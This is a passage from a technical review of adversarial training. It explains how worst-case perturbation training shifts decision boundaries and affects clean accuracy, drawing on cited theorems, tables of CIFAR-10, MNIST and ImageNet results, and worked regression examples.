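If the classifier keeps the island, it gets the minority examples there wrong, which costs qw. It must also pay for two boundary points. Each has a strip of width ε on either side, in which the correctly classified examples have density p, so the four strips cost 4pε. If the classifier deletes the island, there are no boundary points, but it gets all the examples of the favoured class on the island wrong, which costs pw. Errors on the minority examples outside are the same in both cases. Keeping the island is better only if qw + 4pε is less than pw, or

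w > 4pε / (p − q)

The Bayes classifier keeps the island at any width. Under worst-case training, the smallest island that survives depends on the label noise:

| Minority share q | Smallest surviving width |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4ε |
| 0.1 | 4.5ε |
| 0.2 | 5.3ε |
| 0.3 | 7ε |
| 0.4 | 12ε |
| 0.45 | 22ε |

On a line of length 10 with q = 0.2, an island of width 1 disappears once ε passes 0.19, which raises the clean error from 20% to 26%.

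The same rule explains why worst-case training helps on noisy data. Sampling accidents often appear as narrow islands with a weak majority, and these islands disappear first as the radius grows. But the rule depends only on an island's width and majority, so a real subgroup that is equally narrow and noisy disappears at the same radius.

Frank proved more generally that, for inputs on a line, any optimal robust classifier is equivalent to one whose regions, and the gaps between them, are all wider than 2ε. Frank also proved that if the data fill an interval and no label is certain, regions can merge or vanish as the radius grows, but their number never increases.

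She also found that several classifiers can share the lowest robust error but differ in clean error. In one of her examples, the labels contain no noise and an island of width 0.5 holds 10% of the data. At a radius of 1/8, deleting the island gives a clean error of 10%. Keeping only its middle half gives a clean error of 5% but the same robust error, because every example in that half is within reach of the boundary. In another example, the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the more likely class has a 75% chance on each side of zero. Any boundary within ε of zero then gives the same robust error. At a radius of 0.2, the clean error can therefore be anything from 25% to 30%, and the min-max objective does not favour the lower figure. Above a radius of 1/3, the optimal classifier predicts a single class and has a clean error of 50%.

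### How far the boundary can move

Morris and colleagues proved that the boundary moves by at most a constant times ε when the Bayes boundary is smooth, and by at most a constant times √ε when it has corners. Ignoring the constants, a radius of 0.01 allows a movement of 0.01 in the smooth case and 0.1 at a corner. An earlier bound, proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), would have allowed 0.68 in ten dimensions. The new exponents do not depend on the dimension d, but the constant typically grows with it, in proportion to d in the smooth case.

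A right-angled corner shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the classifier rounds the corner into a quarter circle of radius r. This removes two straight pieces of length r and adds an arc of length πr/2, so the boundary becomes about 0.43r shorter and the penalty falls by an amount proportional to εr. The area cut off is proportional to r². Within it, the difference between the class densities is proportional to r, because the classes are equally likely at the boundary and the difference grows gradually away from it. The extra clean error is therefore proportional to r³. Balancing r³ against εr gives r proportional to √ε.

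By the same reasoning, the boundary movements caused by small radii reduce clean accuracy very little in this setting. At a corner with r proportional to √ε, the added clean error is of order ε^1.5. Along a smooth stretch, a shift of order ε misclassifies a strip of that width. The class densities in the strip differ by order ε, so the added error is of order ε².

The norm determines which boundaries count as smooth. Under the maximum norm, a square with sides parallel to the axes counts as smooth because the perturbation set has the same shape.

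The theorem assumes that the class densities are continuous and that data is present everywhere. Without data everywhere, the boundary could move through empty regions without increasing the risk. The theorem also assumes that, near the Bayes boundary, the difference between the class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. This rules out wide bands where both labels are equally likely. The continuity condition also excludes the island example, where the densities jump at the edges.

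A limit of order ε on how far the boundary moves does not guarantee that every region survives. With q = 0.2, the widest island that disappears is 5.3ε across, so its centre is 2.7ε from its edge. A distribution with narrower islands has a larger constant in the theorem, and the limit is useful only when ε is small compared with the boundary features that matter.

### What a finite sample can support

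To locate the boundary to within ε everywhere from a finite sample, a classifier would presumably need at least one example in every ball of radius ε, or about ε^(−d) examples in d dimensions. The proof by Morris and colleagues requires more because it compares the sample with the full distribution, and the mismatch between them is hardest to control near the edges of the regions. For smooth boundaries, their guarantee requires an example in every ball of radius about ε², or roughly ε^(−2d) examples. For boundaries with corners, where the guarantee is weaker, ε^(−1.5d) examples are enough.

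Solving this requirement for the radius gives the smallest radius that a dataset can support. For inputs in a region of width 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the smallest radius that 100,000 examples can support is about 0.06 with two features and 0.56 with ten, which is more than half the width of the region. The requirement is sufficient but not necessary, and real data often vary along far fewer directions than they have features.

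Finite samples also set a lower limit on useful radii, which is half the smallest distance between training examples with different labels. Below this limit, the perturbation sets of examples with different labels do not overlap, so an unrestricted classifier can reach zero robust training error by fitting every label, including the wrong ones. Such a radius leaves the noise in the fit, as with the interpolation threshold in linear regression.

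Once perturbation sets from different classes overlap, some errors are unavoidable. Suppose the two classes are equally common, and each example is paired with at most one example of the other class, no more than 2ε away. At least one example in each pair must count as a robust error, since the point halfway between them can have only one label. A duality result that García Trillos and Murray extended to unequal classes shows that the lowest achievable robust error is exactly half the share of examples that have a partner when as many pairs as possible are formed.

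### Overlap, margin and invariance in deep networks

Such overlaps are rare on standard image datasets at the usual radii. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes under the maximum norm. The closest pair was 0.21 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. At a radius of 8/255, the perturbation sets of two images overlap only if the images are less than 0.063 apart. Some classifier could therefore classify every perturbed training image correctly, so the fall in deep networks' clean accuracy must come from how they fit the space between the images.

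Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off* that adversarial training pushes the boundary much further away than necessary in the directions in which an ordinary network is easiest to fool. To correct this, they add helper examples that lie beyond the usual perturbation in those directions and carry the label that an ordinary network gives to the perturbed image. The helpers stop the boundary from moving too far and improve clean accuracy with little loss of robustness.

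A perturbation can also change what an image shows, even if no other image in the dataset is that close. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits within the radius until people read them as different digits, but robust networks still gave the original labels. This excessive invariance is the counterpart of a deleted island. The radius is larger than the distance to the true boundary, and the network has learned to ignore a difference that changes the correct label.

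These findings resemble what the theory predicts, but they do not follow from it. The theorems assume two classes, a loss that counts errors, and a classifier that can represent any decision boundary. Neural networks minimise a smooth loss, can represent only a limited range of boundaries, and may stop training far from the optimum. They can also lose accuracy by giving up weakly predictive features, an effect that the geometry of a two-class boundary does not describe.

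Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training makes a network's boundary simpler. The penalty on boundary length implies that it should, and García Trillos and Murray cite measurements of lower curvature in robust networks. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) takes the more common view that separating whole neighbourhoods makes the boundary more complicated. Both can be true at different radii or in different places. A boundary around a thousand separate balls can be very long even if it has no detail finer than a ball.

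### Hard examples

If worst-case training damages the boundary, the examples nearest to it should suffer most. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They ranked the images by how often a network misclassified them in the course of training, and then trained new networks on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest. Clean test accuracy was:

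| Training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.5% | 61.6% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.6% | 19.9% |

Ordinary training worked almost as well with the hard images as with the easy ones. Adversarial training lost 17 points on the easy images and 58 on the hard ones, where its robust accuracy of 8.7% was below the 10% expected from guessing. So the composition of a small dataset can matter as much as its size.

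Networks trained on the full dataset fit the hard images by memorising them. When Lee and colleagues left the 5,000 hardest images out of adversarial training, the network classified almost none of them correctly under perturbation, compared with up to 100% when training included them. This memorisation increased with the radius, and robust accuracy on test images fell as it developed.

Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest left clean accuracy at 87.3%. The hard images evidently contain information about unusual members of each class that the easy ones lack, and a regulariser that suppresses them loses that information. These results are limited evidence about the geometry, because the theoretical model defines a hard example as one close to the boundary, while the experiment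 ranked images by past errors, which also picks out mislabelled and atypical images.

### Adjusting the perturbation or the label

Several methods keep the hard examples but ask less of them. Lee and colleagues soften the training labels in proportion to difficulty. The easiest image keeps a target of 100% for its class, and harder images get lower targets, with the remainder spread over the other classes. The network then has less reason to memorise. They compared this with removing the hardest 10% of images and with softening all labels equally. These are the clean accuracies on CIFAR-10:

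| Radius (brightness levels) | Adversarial training alone | Hardest 10% removed | Labels softened equally | Labels softened by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 87.2% | 86.4% | 87.0% | 87.1% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 91.2% | 92.2% | 92.1% |
| 2 | 94.2% | 93.0% | 94.6% | 94.1% |

Softening by difficulty raised robust accuracy at radius 8 from 51.8% to 54.0% under the stronger of two attacks, but left clean accuracy unchanged. Results on other datasets were similar. On STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images, clean accuracy fell from 67.0% to 66.2%. The clearest gain was on CIFAR-100 in combination with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with a separate term for clean error, where clean accuracy rose from 60.8% to 63.3%.

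Reducing the radius had a much larger effect than any of these adjustments. Cutting it from 8 brightness levels to 2 raised clean accuracy by seven points, but the model lost protection against larger perturbations.

Interpolated adversarial training uses weighted mixtures of two images, both clean and perturbed, and mixes their labels in the same proportions so that predictions change gradually between examples. Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), who introduced the method in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, reported that ordinary adversarial training raised the clean error on CIFAR-10 from 4.4% to 12.3%, but only to 6.5% with interpolation. This suggests that much of the damage occurs between training images.

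Other methods give each example its own radius or weight. Some put more weight on examples near the boundary because these are the most vulnerable, while others perturb them less because they are the easiest to spoil. Wang and colleagues tested smaller perturbations on CIFAR-10, where their default radius was 8 brightness levels. They classed an image as a boundary example if the network got it right but a perturbation of 0.8 levels could change the answer. Cutting the perturbations of these images to 0.8 levels or to zero had almost no effect on robust accuracy, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Making the same cuts for the remaining images made the network much less robust.

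The full method uses a smaller radius for boundary examples and adds a term related to interpolation. It perturbs two augmented copies of the same image, mixes them, and trains the network to give the mixture a prediction mixed in the same way. This is meant to let the network's internal representation change as an input approaches the boundary, as long as the predicted class stays the same. For someone who wants only clean accuracy, the experiment with separate radii is more informative than the combined method. Full-strength perturbations near the boundary reduced clean accuracy and added almost no robustness, whereas large perturbations elsewhere mattered mainly for defence.

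## Image classifiers trained on growing shares of the data

Tsipras and colleagues tested how the effect of adversarial training depends on the number of training examples. They trained networks on subsets of increasing size from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet, which merges similar classes into broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. At each size, they compared ordinary training with PGD training at several radii by measuring accuracy on clean test images.

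Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, clearly on MNIST but only weakly on the other two datasets. The advantage shrank as the subsets grew, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than the ordinary ones. According to Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training helps when the data are too scarce for ordinary training to find a good classifier and a good classifier has to ignore the perturbations anyway. They suggest that ignoring small changes in brightness, which rarely matter for recognising a digit, may be less important for photographs.

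Other experiments on CIFAR-10 had the opposite result, so a small sample does not guarantee a benefit. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and standard training narrowed as the training set grew. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) found that adversarial training can reduce even robust accuracy when there are few images and the perturbations mask part of the picture.

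### Clean accuracy on the full datasets

On all the training images, the result depends heavily on the radius. Tsipras and colleagues also trained on batches that were half clean and half perturbed:

| Dataset and perturbation | Ordinary | Half perturbed | All perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, maximum norm, 0.1 | 99.31% | 99.43% | 99.36% |
| MNIST, maximum norm, 0.3 | 99.31% | 99.17% | 97.37% |
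| MNIST, Euclidean norm, 0.5 | 99.31% | 99.35% | 99.41% |
| MNIST, Euclidean norm, 2.5 | 99.31% | 99.12% | 97.79% |
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm, 2/255 | 92.20% | 90.13% | 89.64% |
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm, 8/255 | 92.20% | 84.72% | 79.57% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm, 20/255 | 92.20% | 92.04% | 91.77% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm, 320/255 | 92.20% | 81.74% | 75.75% |

At the smallest radii on MNIST, adversarial training still improved clean accuracy, but by only 4 to 12 of the 10,000 test digits. On CIFAR-10, every radius reduced clean accuracy, and mixing in clean images recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

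Johnson and Rim (2026) also found almost no effect on full MNIST in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. They used a perturbation radius of 7.5% of each image's Euclidean length, or about 0.7 on average. Clean accuracy was 99.48% with ordinary training, 99.46% with 40-step PGD and 99.43% with 3-step PGD. Their own method, which penalises sensitive directions without searching for the worst perturbation, reached 99.53%, but they chose that network from 25 random starts by its validation performance. At most ten test digits separate the four networks, and Johnson and Rim call the order inconclusive. With so few errors left to remove, a benefit would be hard to detect on full MNIST. Adversarial training can still reduce accuracy at large radii, and it is slower. An epoch with 40 PGD steps took about twenty times as long as an ordinary one.

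### Robust and non-robust features

To explain the loss at large sample sizes, Tsipras and colleagues built a two-class problem that they could analyse exactly. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each feature has the same sign as the label in only 51% of examples. But their average has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its sign matches the label in 99.87% of examples. An accurate classifier should therefore rely on the weak features and largely ignore the strong one.

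If every feature can move by up to 0.06, which is twice η, the worst perturbation shifts each weak feature towards the wrong class, changing its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The perturbed weak features then have exactly the distribution that unperturbed ones have in the other class. The sign of their average is right only 0.13% of the time, and no other way of combining them can help. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. Tsipras and colleagues call the strong feature robust and the weak ones non-robust.

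They proved that no classifier can be both very accurate and robust on this problem. Suppose a classifier makes 1% errors on clean data. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of clean examples, so the classifier must get at least four-fifths of those right by following the weak features. After the perturbation, the 95% of examples with a correct strong feature look just like them: the strong feature points to one class and the weak features to the other. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, which is now the wrong choice. It can therefore be right on at most one-fifth of the 95%, or 19%. In the remaining 5% of examples every feature points to the wrong class, so they cannot raise this limit. If the strong feature agrees with the label with probability p, the general bound is

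robust accuracy ≤ clean error × p / (1 − p)

Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training lowers the clean accuracy of a support vector machine with unlimited data. Ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training puts all the weight on the strong feature and gets 95% on both. In a linear classifier, the weak features lose their weight at an even smaller perturbation radius, ε = η, because each unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the average margin and the worst perturbation subtracts ε.

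### From the theorem to small samples

The theorem applies to the whole distribution, so collecting more data cannot remove this loss. It implies nothing about small samples, so it does not predict a crossover or show that adversarial training ever improves clean accuracy.

The same data model can explain the benefit once it accounts for sampling error. In a small sample, ordinary training also gives weight to chance correlations. Tsipras and colleagues saw signs of this in a linear classifier that separates handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave nonzero weights even to pixels with almost no correlation with the label, while adversarial training gave them only to pixels above a certain correlation.

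A simple training rule makes the effect calculable. Limit every weight to between −1 and +1, and choose the weights that maximise the average margin. Ordinary training then gives each feature a weight of +1 or −1, according to the sign of its average product with the label in the sample. Adversarial training does the same for features whose average product is larger than ε in size, and gives all the others a weight of zero. With the 10,000 weak features and the strong one, the expected clean accuracy is:

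| Training examples | Ordinary | Adversarial, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 59% |
| 100 | 76% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 95% |

With 100 examples, ordinary training gives 38% of the weak features the wrong sign. Adversarial training with a radius of 0.5 removes practically all the weak features and keeps the strong one, whose average product with the label is about 0.9. As the sample grows, the signs of the weak features become reliable, and ordinary training overtakes adversarial training at roughly 620 examples. Adversarial training falls behind because it cannot use the additional information, not because it gets worse.

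The radius has to exceed the chance correlations, the largest of which is about √(2 log d / n) for n examples, or 0.43 for 100 examples. Ribeiro and colleagues found the same scaling for linear regression. A radius of 0.06 leaves more than half of the weak features in place and raises accuracy only from 76% to 79%. With ten examples, the largest chance correlations are bigger than the strong feature's correlation, so no radius can separate them. Adversarial training therefore works as a regulariser here only if the sample is large enough to identify the robust feature but too small to identify the signs of the others.

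### When more data makes a robust model worse

A crossover only requires ordinary training to improve faster. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2021), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, asked whether additional data can make an adversarially trained model worse in absolute terms on clean test data. They studied the training rule just described, for two classes whose features have means +μ and −μ, and distinguished three regimes:

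- With a weak adversary, whose radius is below some fraction of μ, more data always reduces the clean test loss.
- With a medium adversary, whose radius is slightly below μ, the loss falls, then rises, then falls again. The rising stage becomes arbitrarily long as the radius approaches μ.
- With a strong adversary, whose radius exceeds μ, more data eventually always increases the loss.

The case of a single feature shows how the strong regime arises. Let μ be 1 and the standard deviation 2. The correct weight is +1, and the clean test loss is minus the average weight that training produces:

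| Training examples | Average weight, radius 0.5 | Radius 0.9 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

At a radius of 1.5, the feature gets a weight only if its average in the sample exceeds 1.5. The true average is about 1, but small samples often overestimate it enough to pass that threshold. More data hurts because a large sample estimates the average accurately, which reduces the weight to zero.

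The same calculation casts doubt on the medium regime. When the radius is below μ, the chance that the sample average exceeds the radius can only grow as the sample gets larger, so the average weight rises steadily. For a single feature, the rise and fall in the theorem therefore does not seem to follow from the paper's definition of the robust classifier. Simulations with a loss that counts errors are better evidence for the rise and fall. With μ and the standard deviation both set to 1, clean error in these simulations fell with more data at radii up to 0.5, rose and then fell at radii between 0.7 and 1, and rose at radii above 1.

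Min and colleagues also constructed an example in which additional training points can only do harm. The inputs lie in N columns, each with a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ. The decision boundary is a step function whose height can differ between columns. Without data it stays at zero, which classifies everything correctly. If a positive training point is added and the perturbation radius ε is greater than 2μ, the boundary must drop below μ − ε to protect that point. This is lower than −μ, so the negative point in the same column falls on the wrong side. Half of the test examples in each newly sampled column are therefore misclassified, and the clean error approaches 50% as more columns are sampled. When the radius is below 2μ, the clean error is zero at every sample size. Min and colleagues do not intend this as a model of real data.

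In one-dimensional linear regression, they found that more data began to hurt at a perturbation radius somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8 for inputs from a standard normal distribution, and between 4 and 7 for whole-number inputs averaging 6. They suggest that the gaps between whole numbers protect the model. The scale of the inputs is a simpler explanation, since the whole-number inputs are about six times as large.

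Min and colleagues note that perturbations in practice are usually smaller than the signal. That may be true of an image's main features, but the same radius applies to every feature. In the problem Tsipras and colleagues describe, a radius of 0.06 is tiny relative to the strong feature but large enough to overwhelm the weak ones.

### The critical radius

In *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) studied how large the perturbation radius must be before adversarial training differs from ordinary training. For linear regression with d features, n examples and Euclidean perturbations, they proved that this critical radius is of order √(d/n). Well below it, the difference between the two methods at each training step is negligible compared with sampling error. Well above it, the methods diverge, and if d is comparable to n, adversarial training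 shrinks all the coefficients towards zero.

The critical radius is of order √(d/n) because estimating d coefficients from n examples leaves a random error of about √(d/n) in the coefficient vector, and adversarial training moves that vector by an amount proportional to ε. At a radius far below the critical one, the movement is much smaller than the random error, so it is too small to do noticeable harm or to be useful as regularisation.

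For deep networks, Xing and colleagues use a substitute definition: the largest radius at which the loss on perturbed training images is no higher than the clean test loss of an ordinarily trained network. On CIFAR-10 that clean test loss was 0.184. Adversarial training at a radius of 0.5/255 ended with a training loss of 0.180, so the critical radius is about 0.5/255. They measured it for several datasets under the maximum norm:

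| Dataset | Training images | Critical radius | Usual radius for defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 3.3/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.5/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25,000 | 4.0/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 1.0/255 | 8/255 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | full set | 4.9/255 | 8/255 |
| MNIST | 50,000 | 48/255 | 76.5/255 |

The usual radii are all above the critical ones, by a factor of 16 for CIFAR-10. This is consistent with the subset experiments, where MNIST tolerated much larger perturbations. The critical radius also falls faster than the linear theory predicts. With five times as many CIFAR-10 images, it fell by a factor of 6.6 rather than the predicted √5, or about 2.2.

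Model size also affects the critical radius. On MNIST, reducing one layer from 128 units to 16 lowered it from 48/255 to 26/255. Above the critical radius, the gap between training and test loss on perturbed images tended to widen late in training, a problem known as robust overfitting.

The critical radius measures how similar adversarial training is to ordinary training, and Xing and colleagues warn against using it as a rule for choosing ε. A larger dataset makes the two methods easier to tell apart, but does not necessarily make adversarial training worse. Clean accuracy also need not fall steadily above the critical radius. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, found linear problems in which it falls, rises and then falls again as the radius grows. Testing a single radius can therefore be misleading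 for a particular dataset.

### Separate statistics for clean and perturbed images

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so under the crossover account, adversarial training should bring little benefit there. Early results were consistent with this. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), clean accuracy was 78.2% without adversarial training and 78.3% when 4 of the 32 images in each batch were perturbed, and it fell when more were perturbed.

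Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) obtained a clear gain on the full dataset with a method called AdvProp, described in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. They suspected that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy because of batch normalisation. This layer subtracts the batch mean from each internal feature, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Clean and perturbed images produce different means and standard deviations inside the network, so normalising both with one shared set of statistics is slightly wrong for each.

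AdvProp keeps two sets of normalisation layers, a main one for clean images and an auxiliary one for perturbed images. All other weights are shared. Each training step has three parts:

1. PGD perturbs a clean batch, using the network with its auxiliary layers.
2. The clean batch passes through the main layers and the perturbed batch through the auxiliary ones.
3. The two losses are added, and one update reduces their sum.

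AdvProp discards the auxiliary layers at test time and keeps a network trained throughout with the clean loss as part of its objective. It therefore does not contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which rules out a single classifier that is both very accurate and robust, because AdvProp only needs the accuracy.

Xie and colleagues compared one and two sets of layers, with perturbations of up to 4 brightness levels. ResNet and EfficientNet are two families of image networks, and higher numbers mean larger versions:

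| Network | Ordinary training | One set of layers | Two sets (AdvProp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

The second set of layers turned a loss of accuracy into a gain for the ResNets. It made little difference for the largest EfficientNet here, where mixing clean and perturbed images with ordinary normalisation already gave 0.6 of the 0.7 points gained. Xie and colleagues attribute this to small perturbations and a network large enough to represent both kinds of image. After AdvProp training, switching from the main to the auxiliary layers lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points on B0 but only 1.9 on B7, which fits that explanation. However, ResNet-200 is also large and still lost accuracy with one set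 of normalisation layers, so architecture must play a part.

The best radius was also larger for the larger network. B0's accuracy was 77.6% at a radius of 1 brightness level, better than with ordinary training, but fell to 77.1% at a radius of 4. B7's accuracy rose from 85.0% at a radius of 1 to 85.2% at 4 and 85.3% at 6. With one set of layers, a radius of 6 lowered B7's accuracy to 85.0%.

Training EfficientNet-B3 on perturbed images alone lowered its accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%. Finishing the training on clean images brought it back to 81.5%, and the same schedule raised B7 from 84.5% to 84.8%. These results suggest that training on perturbed images can help a network classify clean ones, provided that clean images determine the final fit.

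The AdvProp results weaken the case for a crossover at a fixed number of images. The study's largest network had 88 million weights, about 70 per training image, so it could still overfit a dataset of more than a million images. The gains were at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than B4 and at least 0.6 points for larger ones.

### Augmentation when data are scarce

Separate normalisation layers protected clean accuracy in AdvProp, but they protect robustness in the later *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (Addepalli, Jain and Babu, 2022). This method uses one set of layers for images with simple augmentation (random crops and horizontal flips) and another for images with AutoAugment, which also applies stronger changes such as shifts in colour and contrast. It does not separate clean images from perturbed ones. On CIFAR-10, merging the two sets left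 clean accuracy at 86.7% but reduced robust accuracy from 51.8% to 43.6%.

Simple augmentation substantially improves clean accuracy in adversarial training. When Addepalli and colleagues adversarially trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 76.3% without augmentation and 82.4% with crops and flips. Replacing crops and flips with AutoAugment raised clean accuracy by only 0.1 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 points. They argue that stronger augmentation adds variety but also makes the training images less like the test images, and that this harms adversarial training more than standard training because adversarial perturbations act on individual pixels.

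Their full method trains on one simple and two strong augmentations of each image, and adds a term that keeps the three predictions similar. Compared with the same adversarial training using only crops and flips, it raised clean accuracy from 82.4% to 86.0% on CIFAR-10, from 62.1% to 66.8% on CIFAR-100, and from 82.3% to 86.0% on ImageNette, a small ten-class subset of ImageNet. Robust accuracy rose by 1.7, 1.2 and 5.4 points respectively. Addepalli and colleagues report that augmentation helps most when data are scarce relative to the difficulty of the task, and saw the same trend on subsets of CIFAR-10.

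All these comparisons are between adversarially trained networks, so they show that augmentation makes adversarial training less harmful, but not whether worst-case perturbations add anything to good augmentation. Xie and colleagues tested that on ImageNet, at a radius of 4. For EfficientNet-B0, AutoAugment alone added 0.5 points to a basic pipeline, and adding AdvProp reduced the gain to 0.3. For B7, AutoAugment alone added 0.5 points, AdvProp alone 0.9, and the two together 1.2.

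## A curve-fitting problem where more data removes the harm

In the problem Tsipras and colleagues constructed, perturbations can erase the weak features, so a robust classifier loses accuracy however much data it has. Raghunathan and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, looked for harm where accuracy and robustness do not conflict. They designed a regression problem in which perturbations never change the correct answer and the model can represent a curve that is both accurate and robust. Ordinary and adversarial training both find that curve with unlimited data, but adversarial training has the higher clean error when there are few examples.

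In the 2019 CIFAR-10 figures, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 3.5% to 45.8% but, as Mądry and colleagues had found, lowered clean accuracy, here from 95.2% to 87.3%. The drop was puzzling because the network classified all its training images correctly, perturbed or not, so it was flexible enough for the task, and a perturbation that people cannot notice should not change what the photograph shows. The remaining possible causes were the limited sample and the difficulty of optimising a deep network. The regression problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck at a poor solution, and any harm must come from the sample.

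### The staircase

Most inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output for each is the number itself. A few inputs lie a short distance ε to either side of a whole number and have the same correct output as that number, so the true curve is shaped like a staircase. The outputs contain random noise. The perturbation set of any input contains the nearest whole number and the two points at distance ε from it. The model is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, and training penalises how much the curve bends.

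A small sample consists almost entirely of whole numbers. A straight line fits those without bending, so ordinary training chooses something close to a line. The line is wrong by ε at the shifted inputs, but they are too rare to matter much. Adversarial training must also fit the shifted points around each training example. Its curve has to flatten at every step in the sample and climb in between, and the sample provides little information about the right shape for such a curve elsewhere.

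A version with ten steps and no noise shows the harm. Steps 0 to 4 each hold 19% of the inputs, and steps 5 to 9 hold 1% each. On every step, 1% of the inputs lie 0.3 to the right of the whole number. If the sample contains only whole numbers, ordinary training produces a line that continues correctly to step 9, with a mean squared error of 0.01 × 0.3² = 0.0009. Adversarial training must keep the curve level from each sampled whole number to the point 0.3 beyond it. The curve therefore leaves the last sampled step with a slope of zero, and it bends least if it stays level from there. If the last sampled step is 4, the model predicts 4 for step 9.

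| Steps in the sample | Ordinary training, error | Adversarial training, error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.0009 | 0.55 |
| 0 to 5 | 0.0009 | 0.30 |
| 0 to 6 | 0.0009 | 0.14 |
| 0 to 7 | 0.0009 | 0.05 |
| 0 to 8 | 0.0009 | 0.01 |
| 0 to 9 | 0.0009 | 0 |

The order reverses in the last row. Once the sample includes every step, adversarial training gets the shifted inputs right even though none were sampled, while the line still misses them. Collecting all five rare steps takes about 230 examples on average.

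The simulations in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* showed the same pattern. With 40 examples, the robust curve was a staircase that predicted badly. With 25,000, it was close to the true curve and had a lower error than the ordinary fit. Each method used whichever penalty strength gave it the lowest test error, so poor tuning does not explain the difference. Adding random members of the perturbation set instead of the worst ones did similar damage in small samples. The design exaggerates the effect by deliberately putting most of the data on the first five steps.

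The harm disappears if the true curve is level instead of a staircase. The robust solution is then also the simplest one, and adversarial training had the lower error at every sample size because it made the fitted curve less sensitive to noise in the outputs. Without noise, the two methods have the same error. The harm here therefore depends on whether a robust solution has to be more complicated than the one ordinary training would find.

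MNIST behaved like the level line. Adversarial training at a radius of 0.3 lowered clean error, most of all on small subsets, and did no harm on the full dataset. Tsipras and colleagues had found a loss of about two points on the full dataset, which the 2019 paper attributes to starting weights that kept their network from converging. CIFAR-10 behaved like the staircase. Adversarial training raised clean error, but by less as the sample grew, the opposite of what Tsipras and colleagues saw. The exception was at about 100 images, where the adversarially trained network was sometimes slightly better. The two sets of experiments may therefore conflict less than they seem to, although at that size both networks were too inaccurate to be of much use.

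### When a correct extra example raises the error

Correct information can make a model worse. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows when this happens in linear regression without noise. The analysis assumes more coefficients than examples, and a training method that picks the smallest coefficients that fit the data exactly.

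Their simplest case has three features. The true coefficients are (1, 0, 2), and the only training example has features (0, 0, 1) and outcome 2. The smallest coefficients that fit it are (0, 0, 2), so the first is wrong by 1 and the others are right. A second example is then added, with features (1, 1, 0) and its correct outcome, 1. The smallest coefficients that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 2). The first coefficient is now wrong by only 0.5, but the second, which was right by luck, is also wrong by 0.5.

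Whether clean error rises depends on how much each feature varies, because a wrong coefficient adds more error on a feature that varies widely. If the first two features are uncorrelated and both have a variance of 1, the mean squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. If the second feature has a variance of 9 instead, the error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5.

For any number of features, they proved that

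error before − error after = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

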